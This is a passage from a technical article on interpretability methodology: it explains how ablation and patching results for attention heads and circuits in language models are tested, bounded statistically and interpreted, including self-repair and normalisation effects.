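| Extra damage, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

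Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their task, while circuits of neurons are task-specific but inconsistent across prompts. The specificity findings hold under both zero and mean ablation.

The extra damage for EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP layers should be interpreted more cautiously. The researchers drew each control from outside the circuit and aimed to match its component types. But Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, and its addition circuit consists of about 24 of them, which leaves about two for the control. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from removing MLP layers instead of heads. The specificity gap does not have this problem because it compares circuits with each other.

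The gap is small because the circuits overlap. On average, the EAP-IG circuits for two tasks share 56% of the heads and MLP layers found in either one. For a single task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits share 23%, so the choice of approximation changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, belong to all six EAP-IG circuits.

There are exceptions. Ablating the components that appeared in the circuit for every addition prompt, but not in the circuit for every prompt of the comparison task, removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so that circuit was not even necessary. The study covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers.

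If a comparison with other tasks shows that a component is shared, the component can still be a real part of how the network does this task, but it does not explain what is particular to the task.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned comparisons of this kind into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They applied the tests to two Tracr programs, whose circuits are known exactly, and to four circuits previously discovered in trained transformers: IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text).

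Three of their tests compare a circuit with an ideal one:

| Test | What an ideal circuit does | Discovered circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscores the full network on about half of the prompts | None |
| Independence | Leaves, when ablated, a network whose scores are unrelated to the original ones | Induction |
| Minimality | Contains no edge that matters as little as a random extra edge | Induction, docstring |

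Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. Shi and colleagues counted a circuit as equivalent to its network if it outscored the network on 40% to 60% of the prompts. The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of the prompts, and the other three circuits outscored their networks on 3% to 10%.

One paper tested minimality by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges and recording how much the score changed. Repeating this many times showed how much removing an unnecessary edge typically changes the score. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could then be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The result for the docstring circuit is uncertain, because it is listed as minimal in the paper's main results but as failing the test in an appendix.

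A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no significant departure from the ideal. With few prompts, a poor circuit can pass because the tests are too weak to detect its flaws. The induction data contained only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

One sufficiency test compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The circuit must beat at least 96 of them to support the conclusion, at the 5% significance level, that it beats more than 90% of all such circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the network's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30%.

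Beating such large random circuits is less impressive than it sounds, because even a large random circuit can easily miss an edge that the task needs. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 0.9, the circuit will include all 100 only about 0.003% of the time. Passing the test shows that a circuit is not an arbitrary part of the network, but the circuit may still be incomplete or too large.

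In their last test, the researchers ablated each circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating random circuits of the same size. Ablating each of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test. When activations from corrupted prompts replaced the originals, ablating the whole network did less damage than ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit, but this did not happen with zero ablation.

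### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a poor control for an ordinary ablation because it has no learned behaviour for the ablation to disrupt. It is more useful when researchers train or search for the intervention itself, since a flexible enough search may succeed on any network, even an untrained one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed this on the IOI task. They hypothesised that the network tracks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained an invertible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite a layer's activation so that one part of it would hold this variable. To test the map, they copied that part from one prompt to another and checked whether the network gave the answer the hypothesis predicted.

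Sutter and colleagues found that, with a flexible nonlinear map, the prediction was right 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The same result in a trained model would therefore be no evidence of how that model solves the task. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task that the network performs.

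Linear maps did better on this control. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained. But a linear method can fail the control too. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP layer with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing the control to fit the claim. Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can randomise one block, randomly rotate the activations or use a partly trained checkpoint. For example, if the claim is that a particular block learned to do something, randomising only that block tests this more directly than randomising the whole network.

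### Variation between samples of prompts

A result may beat every control and still depend on which prompts the researchers used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean effect.

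This alone would not make the average unreliable, since with 100 independent prompts the standard error would be only 5% of the mean. But circuit discovery also requires deciding which edges to keep, and a small change in the average can move an edge across the cutoff. The fast approximations add their own noise, with standard deviations that often exceed the mean.

Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of circuits by bootstrapping, drawing new datasets at random, with replacement, from the original prompts. They repeated the circuit search on 100 such datasets for each of three tasks and three models. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the edges found in either. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this overlap for at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

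### The reported score as an average

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the uncertainty in a score after researchers have chosen the circuit or explanation to test. The method, CIF for short, treats the reported quantity as

θ = E[Y(x, i)]

where x is an input drawn from a stated distribution, i is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. If the researchers always patch the same heads, the intervention distribution contains only that patch. If they choose a head at random each time, θ is an average over heads as well as prompts.

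For patching, Y is the recovery, which is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores that the patch closes. A recovery below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. For a test of a simplified model, Y can instead be 1 when the model's answer differs from the original network's under the same intervention and 0 when the two agree. The simplified model's fidelity is then 1 − θ.

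Suppose the researchers fix the number of tests n in advance and draw them independently. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval from the sample average minus ε to the sample average plus ε contains θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A half-width of 0.05 requires log(40)/0.005 = 737.8 tests, rounded up to 738. A half-width of 0.025 requires four times as many, or 2,952.

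The interval applies only to the stated distributions. A score from the fifteen IOI templates may not be accurate for sentences of another form, however many names and places the researchers put into the templates.

### Checking results repeatedly

Researchers often check the results while an experiment is running and stop once they seem clear. The interval above is not valid for this practice, because its 5% limit on the chance of being wrong applies to one sample size chosen in advance. Each additional check is another chance to catch the average when it is too high or too low.

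A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a probability of at least 95% that all of them contain θ. Researchers can therefore stop whenever they like. Asiaee's simplest version divides the allowed error among all possible sample sizes, giving

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

to sample size n. These amounts add up to δ. Using δₙ in place of δ makes each interval wider. After 738 tests, the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 tests.

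Most of these tests are unnecessary if the scores vary little. CIF's alternative is a betting method, which imagines a gambler for every candidate value m of the average. The gambler bets on whether the next score will be above or below m, at odds that are fair if m is the true average. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 5%, so the confidence sequence excludes any m whose gambler has done so. When the scores cluster tightly, gamblers with a wrong m reach that threshold quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this method typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

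Asiaee tested the method on the digit classifier described below, checking the interval after every 10 tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs at a nominal confidence of 95%, the betting interval contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

### What CIF certified

Asiaee applied CIF to sets of heads in GPT-2 small, copying their activations from a clean IOI prompt into a corrupted one. The last two columns give the number of tests the betting method needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that average recovery is at least 0.90 or 0.95:

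| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests for 0.90 | Tests for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The estimates are precise, but they do little to show which heads belong in the circuit. The three name movers alone recover 0.964, but as in the "Nobel Peace" example, this does not show that the earlier heads are unnecessary. According to Asiaee, CIF certifies an estimate for a given metric and distribution but cannot establish that the metric captures the mechanism.

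The second experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits. Asiaee reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to a smaller number in several ways. In each test, every remaining unit had a fixed chance of taking its value from another image, and the simplified and original networks agreed if they chose the same digit. These are the results with 256 units left:

| How Asiaee simplified the layer | Fidelity, 10% chance of a swap | Tests to certify 0.90 | Fidelity, 50% chance of a swap |
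|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the units that vary most | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merged units with a fitted linear map | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Kept random units | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

At 10%, several simplified models were certifiably at least 90% faithful, but at 50% none were, whatever their size. A claim that a model is 90% faithful is therefore incomplete without the intervention distribution.

The random units, which serve as a control, also passed at 10%, so the certificate alone does not show that a method chose its units well. A fourth method, which zeroed units by structured pruning, scored 0.105 at 50%, about chance for ten digits and far below the score for random units.

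CIF also lets researchers test suspected failures more often than they occur in the stated distribution, and then give those tests less weight in the average. In a small comparison, however, ordinary random sampling required the lowest median number of tests, both to show that a poor model was below 0.70 and to certify a good one at 0.90.

### The cost of clipping

CIF clips recovery to between 0 and 1 because Hoeffding's inequality requires a score with fixed limits. Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values may come from off-distribution activations rather than meaningful effects. But clipping also hides overshoot. A patch that recovers 140% of the gap on every prompt gets a clipped average of 1, the same as a patch that recovers exactly 100%. Clipping would also hide the scores above 100% that Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

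Clipping can also make a useless patch look helpful. Suppose a patch has a recovery of 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half. The average is 0, but clipping the negative scores to 0 raises it to 0.25. A clipped score should therefore be compared with the clipped score of a random patch, not with 0.

Wider limits reduce the problem but require more tests. Clipping to between −0.5 and 1.5 doubles the range, which quadruples the number of tests the fixed-sample interval needs, from 738 to 2,952. Whatever limits researchers choose, they can report the unclipped average and the share of prompts beyond each limit.

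### Scanning many components

If a researcher tested each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% level and none of them mattered, about seven would still appear significant on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this problem by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Without a correction for the number of tests, several directions in the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon's brain scan, also analyzed without this correction, showed apparent responses to photographs of people.

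Selection also inflates the estimated size of an effect. The head with the largest estimate is likely to have a positive sampling error, so its estimated effect will tend to be smaller on new prompts.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error probability by the number of components. The intervals then hold for all components at once, including whichever head looks best. For a half-width of 0.05, the correction raises the number of tests per head from 738 to 1,732. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small need 2,816 tests each, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of components. Researchers can use the same prompts for every component, but they still have to run each intervention.

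Comparisons with random controls need more draws when many components are tested. With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Twenty draws are enough for a single test at the 5% level, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Testing 144 heads at the same level with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 2,879 draws.

### The CIF checklist

Asiaee's checklist for reporting a result has four items:

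1. State the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the bounded score.
2. Report a confidence sequence as well as the estimate.
3. If the sampling was adaptive, report how much of it was directed at suspected failures and confirm that the average corrects for this.
4. After scanning many components, either correct for the number of comparisons or state that the intervals are optimistic because of selection.

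## Why an ablation effect is not an intrinsic measure of importance

Suppose researchers have estimated an ablation effect precisely, compared it with suitable controls and corrected for the number of components they scanned. The result still does not measure how important the component is in itself. The argument has three premises:

1. An intrinsic measure of importance would depend on the component alone.
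2. An ablation effect also depends on the replacement value, the prompts, the metric and the state of the rest of the network.
3. No choice of these is right for every question.

If all three are true, an ablation effect describes a comparison between two runs of a network, not a property of the component.

Premise 1 defines "intrinsic". A head's weights are intrinsic in this sense because they stay the same if someone copies the head into another network. The argument needs premise 3 because a quantity that varies with conditions can still have a useful standard value. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but chemists can list a single boiling point because they agreed on a standard pressure. If one set of conditions were right for every ablation, researchers could define importance as the effect under those conditions.

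### Three heads and two answers

Imagine a network that chooses between the answers X and Y. Three heads write directly to the output, and nothing later responds to them. Each head adds the following amount to the logit of X minus the logit of Y:

| Head | Prompts with answer X | Prompts with answer Y | Mean over equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −4 | 0 |
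| Total | 7 | −3 | 2 |

Head A favours X on every prompt, so it carries no information about which answer is right. B and C favour the right answer each time. On X prompts, ablating one head lowers the logit difference by these amounts:

| Replacement value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Activation from a Y prompt | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A has a larger effect than B under zero ablation and a smaller effect than B under the other two methods, although the network is the same. Only zero ablation removes A's constant push towards X. Resampling from a Y prompt also makes B and C push towards the wrong answer, which doubles their effects.

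The effect of an ablation also depends on the prompts. On Y prompts, head A reduces the right answer's lead, so setting A to zero raises Y's lead from 3 to 5. This increase cancels the decrease on X prompts, and zero-ablating A does not change the right answer's average lead over an equal mix of X and Y prompts.

If the metric is accuracy, zero-ablating any one head has no effect on X prompts, because X stays ahead by at least 3. On Y prompts, zero-ablating C turns a lead of 3 for Y into a lead of 1 for X, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. With this metric, the effect of ablating A also depends on whether C is ablated. Zero-ablating A alone leaves the answers to Y prompts unchanged, but if C is already ablated, zero-ablating A changes the answer from X back to Y.

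### One head in two states of the network

In this example, the state of the other heads affects only accuracy, because the logit differences add up. In a trained network, it can also affect the logit difference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows this by noising and denoising the same heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. A head's noising effect is the drop in logit difference from noising it, and its denoising effect is the rise from denoising it.

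A head's denoising and noising effects compare the same two activations. They differ only in whether the rest of the network is processing the corrupted prompt (denoising) or the clean one (noising). Name mover head 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.575, which ranked first of 144 heads, and a noising effect of 0.294, which ranked twelfth. A likely reason is that other heads also supply the right name on a clean prompt, so corrupting this one has less effect.

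The paper calls the noising effect minus the denoising effect the interaction, and proves that

interaction = δᵀ H δ′

where δ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ′ is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head, and H is the average curvature (second derivative) of the metric between the two. If the later computation is linear, H is zero and the two effects are equal. The interaction also tends to be small if the prompts are nearly alike. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

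Using more similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it also changes which heads the experiment can find. With swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompts have three unrelated names, because those prompts remove the repeated name that this head helps to detect.

### Why single effects do not add up

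For any two components or groups of components A and B,

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + I(A, B)

where I(A, B) is whatever the separate effects leave out. It is zero in the three-head example when the metric is the logit difference, but it can be large in practice. In the same IOI experiments, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. These numbers add up to 6.19, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, the other heads help the network give the right name. With the circuit ablated, they push it towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

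An ablation effect can also understate a component's importance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated a community of heads involved in induction and found that ablating them together did far more damage than the total from ablating each one separately. It attributes the difference to redundancy, since ablating one of several heads that do the same job does little damage while the others remain.

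With more than two components, every subset of two or more has its own interaction term. For 26 heads, that makes about 67 million terms. So a chart of single-head effects does not show how the heads divide the behaviour between them, even if every bar is accurate.

### Why a zero effect does not show irrelevance

An ablation effect can be zero because the replacement equals the original output or because effects on different prompts cancel, as with head A. It can also be zero because of redundancy, as in the OR circuit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrated redundancy with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one throw has no effect, but that doesn't make both throws irrelevant. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet found such simultaneous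 redundancy in a large language model, where several causes usually add to each other and so remain detectable one at a time.

Researchers have found components that take over only when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that in GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers changes the IOI logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 individual effects. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score based only on these measurements in the intact network could tell the two apart.

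Removing a component can have almost no effect even when removing just one of its connections has a large effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal.

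Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". Its connection to itself keeps its activation low, and without that connection another input overactivates it, so the player freezes. Removing the whole neuron also removes that input's influence, and the network keeps playing. The network can therefore do without neuron 0, but the neuron is still important to someone who wants to know how the network avoids freezing.

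### Sorting components instead of measuring them

Circuit discovery may not need an exact measure of importance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, acknowledge that if later components fully compensate for an ablation, the ablated component's "true effect" is unclear. But they point out that researchers looking for a circuit only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. Importance is extremely heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in the estimated effects will rarely change which components researchers include in the circuit.

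*Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the activation from another prompt. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, while ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

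Agreement between zero and mean ablation is weaker evidence if a component's mean output is close to zero, because the two interventions are then nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on grammar tasks. The performance drops from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations were nearly zero. In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

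Rushing and Nanda also acknowledge that, on a narrow set of prompts, later components may fully compensate for an ablation or even overcompensate, and borderline components may end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. The IOI circuit shows that the cutoff problem can affect more than a few borderline components. Nine of its heads detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. When *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranked all 144 heads and kept the top 26, the noising ranking included all nine and the denoising ranking included only one.

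The heavy-tail argument is also about fractional errors, but changing the replacement value can remove an effect entirely, as it does for head A, whose effect falls from 2 to 0. The few components with very large effects will probably stand out under most methods, but whether the others count as important often depends on the method.

### Looking for a best replacement value

If one replacement value were best for every purpose, premise 3 would be false, at least for that choice. The most promising candidate is the constant that does the least harm, which optimal ablation uses, but this constant depends on the mix of prompts, and nothing about head B determines which mix is correct. If harm is the average squared change in the logit difference, the best constant for head B is its mean. The mean is 0 when X and Y prompts are equally common, and 0.8 when there are nine X prompts for every Y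 prompt. Moving from the first mix to the second reduces the effect of ablating B on an X prompt from 1 to 0.2.

Researchers could agree on a standard mix, as chemists agreed on a standard pressure. This would make results easier to compare, but the standard would still be wrong for some questions. For example, someone who plans to delete a head without replacing it needs to know the effect of zero ablation.

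### Averaging over many contexts

Another proposal is to measure a component's effect in every possible state of the other components and take an average. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this. Let V(S) be the network's score when only the components in the set S are intact. For component i out of n,

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of components in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages what i adds over all sets of each size, and then averages over the sizes.

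Biologists applied this idea to data from gene and brain lesion experiments in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, brought it to large image classifiers. They point out that it is the only way to divide a network's performance among its components that satisfies three conditions:

- A component that never changes the score gets a value of zero.
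- Two components that are interchangeable in every context get the same value.
- If the metric is the sum of two others, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Shapley values also add up to the difference between the score of the full network and its score with everything ablated, which solves the problem of non-additivity. They can also find useful components. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 filters (the components of an image network) with the highest values from Inception-v3, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. In the Space Invaders network, Fakhar and Hilgetag found that neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value.

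But the Shapley value removes only one of the dependencies in premise 2, the dependence on the current state of the other components. Researchers still have to choose the metric, the prompts and the replacement value. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, replaced each filter's output with its mean. In the three-head example, each head changes the logit difference by the same amount in every context, so its Shapley value equals its single ablation effect. On X prompts, A and B have Shapley values of 2 and 1 with zero ablation but 0 and 1 with mean ablation, so their ranking still reverses.

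The average can also hide how components work together. If the inputs A and B are the only components counted, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both the AND circuit and the OR circuit, even though the AND circuit needs both inputs and the OR circuit needs only one.

The weighting of these contexts is also debatable. The formula gives every set size the same total weight, so for a head in GPT-2 small, half of the weight goes to contexts in which at least 72 of the other 143 heads are ablated. The network never runs in such states by itself. Each head also has 2¹⁴³ contexts, too many to test, so researchers estimate the values from random samples.

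### A parallel from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they switch off part of a brain. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) briefly silenced the motor cortex in rats and an area called the nucleus interface in songbirds. The rats' learned movements and the birds' courtship songs deteriorated severely. Yet both skills recover on their own after permanent lesions of the same areas.

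In the songbirds, the researchers traced the difference to HVC, a downstream song area. Silencing the nucleus interface disturbed HVC, but HVC recovered within days of a permanent lesion to the same area. The immediate loss of song therefore did not show that the nucleus interface was necessary for singing. Recovery after a lesion is also ambiguous, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out, because the lesioned area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have compensated for its loss.

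A trained network with fixed weights does not recover over several days. But as in the songbirds, a large ablation effect may come from disturbing a later component, and a small effect may mean that later components compensated.

### What an effect does support

An effect that depends on the researchers' choices is still a fact about the network, as long as the claim includes those choices. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a hierarchy by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims to evidence. It has three levels, and evidence at one level is not enough for a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

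| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a change to the activations would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The change would cause refusal on other prompts |

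Ablation and patching results averaged over prompts belong to the second level. They show how much an intervention changed a metric on the tested prompts, but not that the targeted components are the only ones that can produce the behaviour or that the result holds for other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues place claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt at the third level and consider them largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for simple ablations, because researchers can rerun the same prompt through the same network with a head set to zero and see whether the output changes. Claims about a concept, such as what the model would have done without "recognising harm", are harder to verify because nobody knows which activations would represent the absence of that concept.

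In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The researchers judged a claim's strength by common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use loosely, so the result is evidence of ambiguous wording, not of false findings.

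More precise wording names the intervention and the conditions:

| Too strong | Supported by the experiment |
|---|---|
| Head A is worth 2 logits. | Setting head A's output to zero lowers the X-minus-Y logit difference by 2 on prompts with the answer X. |
| Head A plays no part in the task. | Replacing head A's output with its mean over equal numbers of X and Y prompts does not change the logit difference. |
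| These 26 heads are the mechanism for IOI in GPT-2 small. | Replacing these heads' outputs at all positions with those from prompts with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average over 1,000 pairs of prompts. |
| These five heads do the mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. | Setting these five heads to zero lowers performance on GSM8K by 40.6%, compared with about 6% for five random heads. |

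## How later components compensate for an ablation

When later components make up for part of what an ablated head contributed, the ablation effect understates that contribution. Rushing and Nanda define this self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Each is the value with the ablation minus the value without it, so a loss is negative. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. If the replacement has no direct effect, ΔDE is −0.5 and self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Replacements from unrelated text usually have a direct effect near zero, because they rarely favour the correct token.

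### Repair, redundancy and breakage

The sign of the result needs care. In each row below, the ablation brings the head's direct effect to zero:

| Response of the later components | Original direct effect | ΔDE | Δlogit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| They make up for half of the loss | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| They overcompensate | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| They work worse than before | 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
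| They cancel half of the gain from losing a harmful head | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The last two rows have the same score but opposite meanings. In the fourth row, the ablation also harmed components that relied on the head, an effect Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. In the fifth, the head had been lowering the correct token's logit, and later components offset part of the increase from ablating it. A self-repair score is therefore hard to interpret without the original direct effect.

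Plain redundancy gives a self-repair score of zero. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference and neither responds to the other. Ablating one lowers the difference from 4 to 2, and the network still gives the right answer because the second head adds the same 2 as before. Comparing the other components' direct effects with and without the ablation can distinguish this from self-repair, but measuring accuracy cannot.

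The formula measures every effect that passes through later components, so it suits only components that write directly to the output. S-inhibition heads affect the output mainly through the name movers, and the formula would count most of this normal influence as breakage. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they studied only the repair of direct effects.

### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues found the first known case in 2022 in the IOI circuit, where backup name movers take over when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later confirmed that this takeover matters to the output. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers sharply reduced the preference for the right name. The study also found that the backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any damage of similar size. From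 5,000 random sets of three heads, it kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and how far they shifted the output. Heads that gained importance after these sets were removed were no more likely than chance to be the backup heads (a score of 0.40, where 0.5 is chance), compared with a score of 0.94 when the name movers were removed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair, since it encourages a network to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated whole layers instead of single heads, used replacement activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. When they ablated attention layer 18, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while the direct effects of the other attention layers hardly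 changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

The late MLP layers responded too. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues then ablated every layer on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect with the sum of the changes in later layers. The two were unrelated for early layers, which have almost no direct effect, and for the last layers, which have few layers after them to respond. The relationship was closest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. The slope of the fit was below one at every layer past the 13th, so later layers did not fully restore the output. They made up for about 70% of the lost logit when a middle layer was ablated. Attention layers supplied much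 of this response when the ablated layer was early, but MLP layers supplied nearly all of it when layer 23 was ablated.

Factual prompts and IOI sentences are narrow samples of what a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset, and replaced the outputs of individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with their outputs on other passages. Most heads have a large direct effect on few tokens, so the researchers averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average.

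Self-repair also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. It ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the whole direct effect on others, where the ablation improved the prediction. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relationship with the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

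They also found self-repair in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation could have compensated for ablating them.

### Normalisation

The final step of the network divides the stream z by its size σ, so the original logit is z · u(t) / σ. Suppose an ablation replaces a head's output c with c̃, changes the size to σ′ and leaves every other component as it was. The new logit is

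(z − c + c̃) · u(t) / σ′ = (σ / σ′) × (logit + ΔDE)

because ΔDE is (c̃ − c) · u(t) / σ. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (σ / σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ / σ′) × ΔDE

If the ablation makes the stream smaller, σ / σ′ is greater than one and the normalisation amplifies everything that remains. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a ΔDE of −0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect, although the stream shrank by only about 2%.

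The residual stream usually shrinks after an ablation because components that predict the same token write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to point in the same direction and lengthen it again.

This kind of self-repair depends on the metric. The normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot restore the correct answer to first place after an ablation displaces it. It also has less effect on a logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit itself. With the average IOI logit difference of 3.56 in place of 10, the same calculation gives a self-repair of only 0.06.

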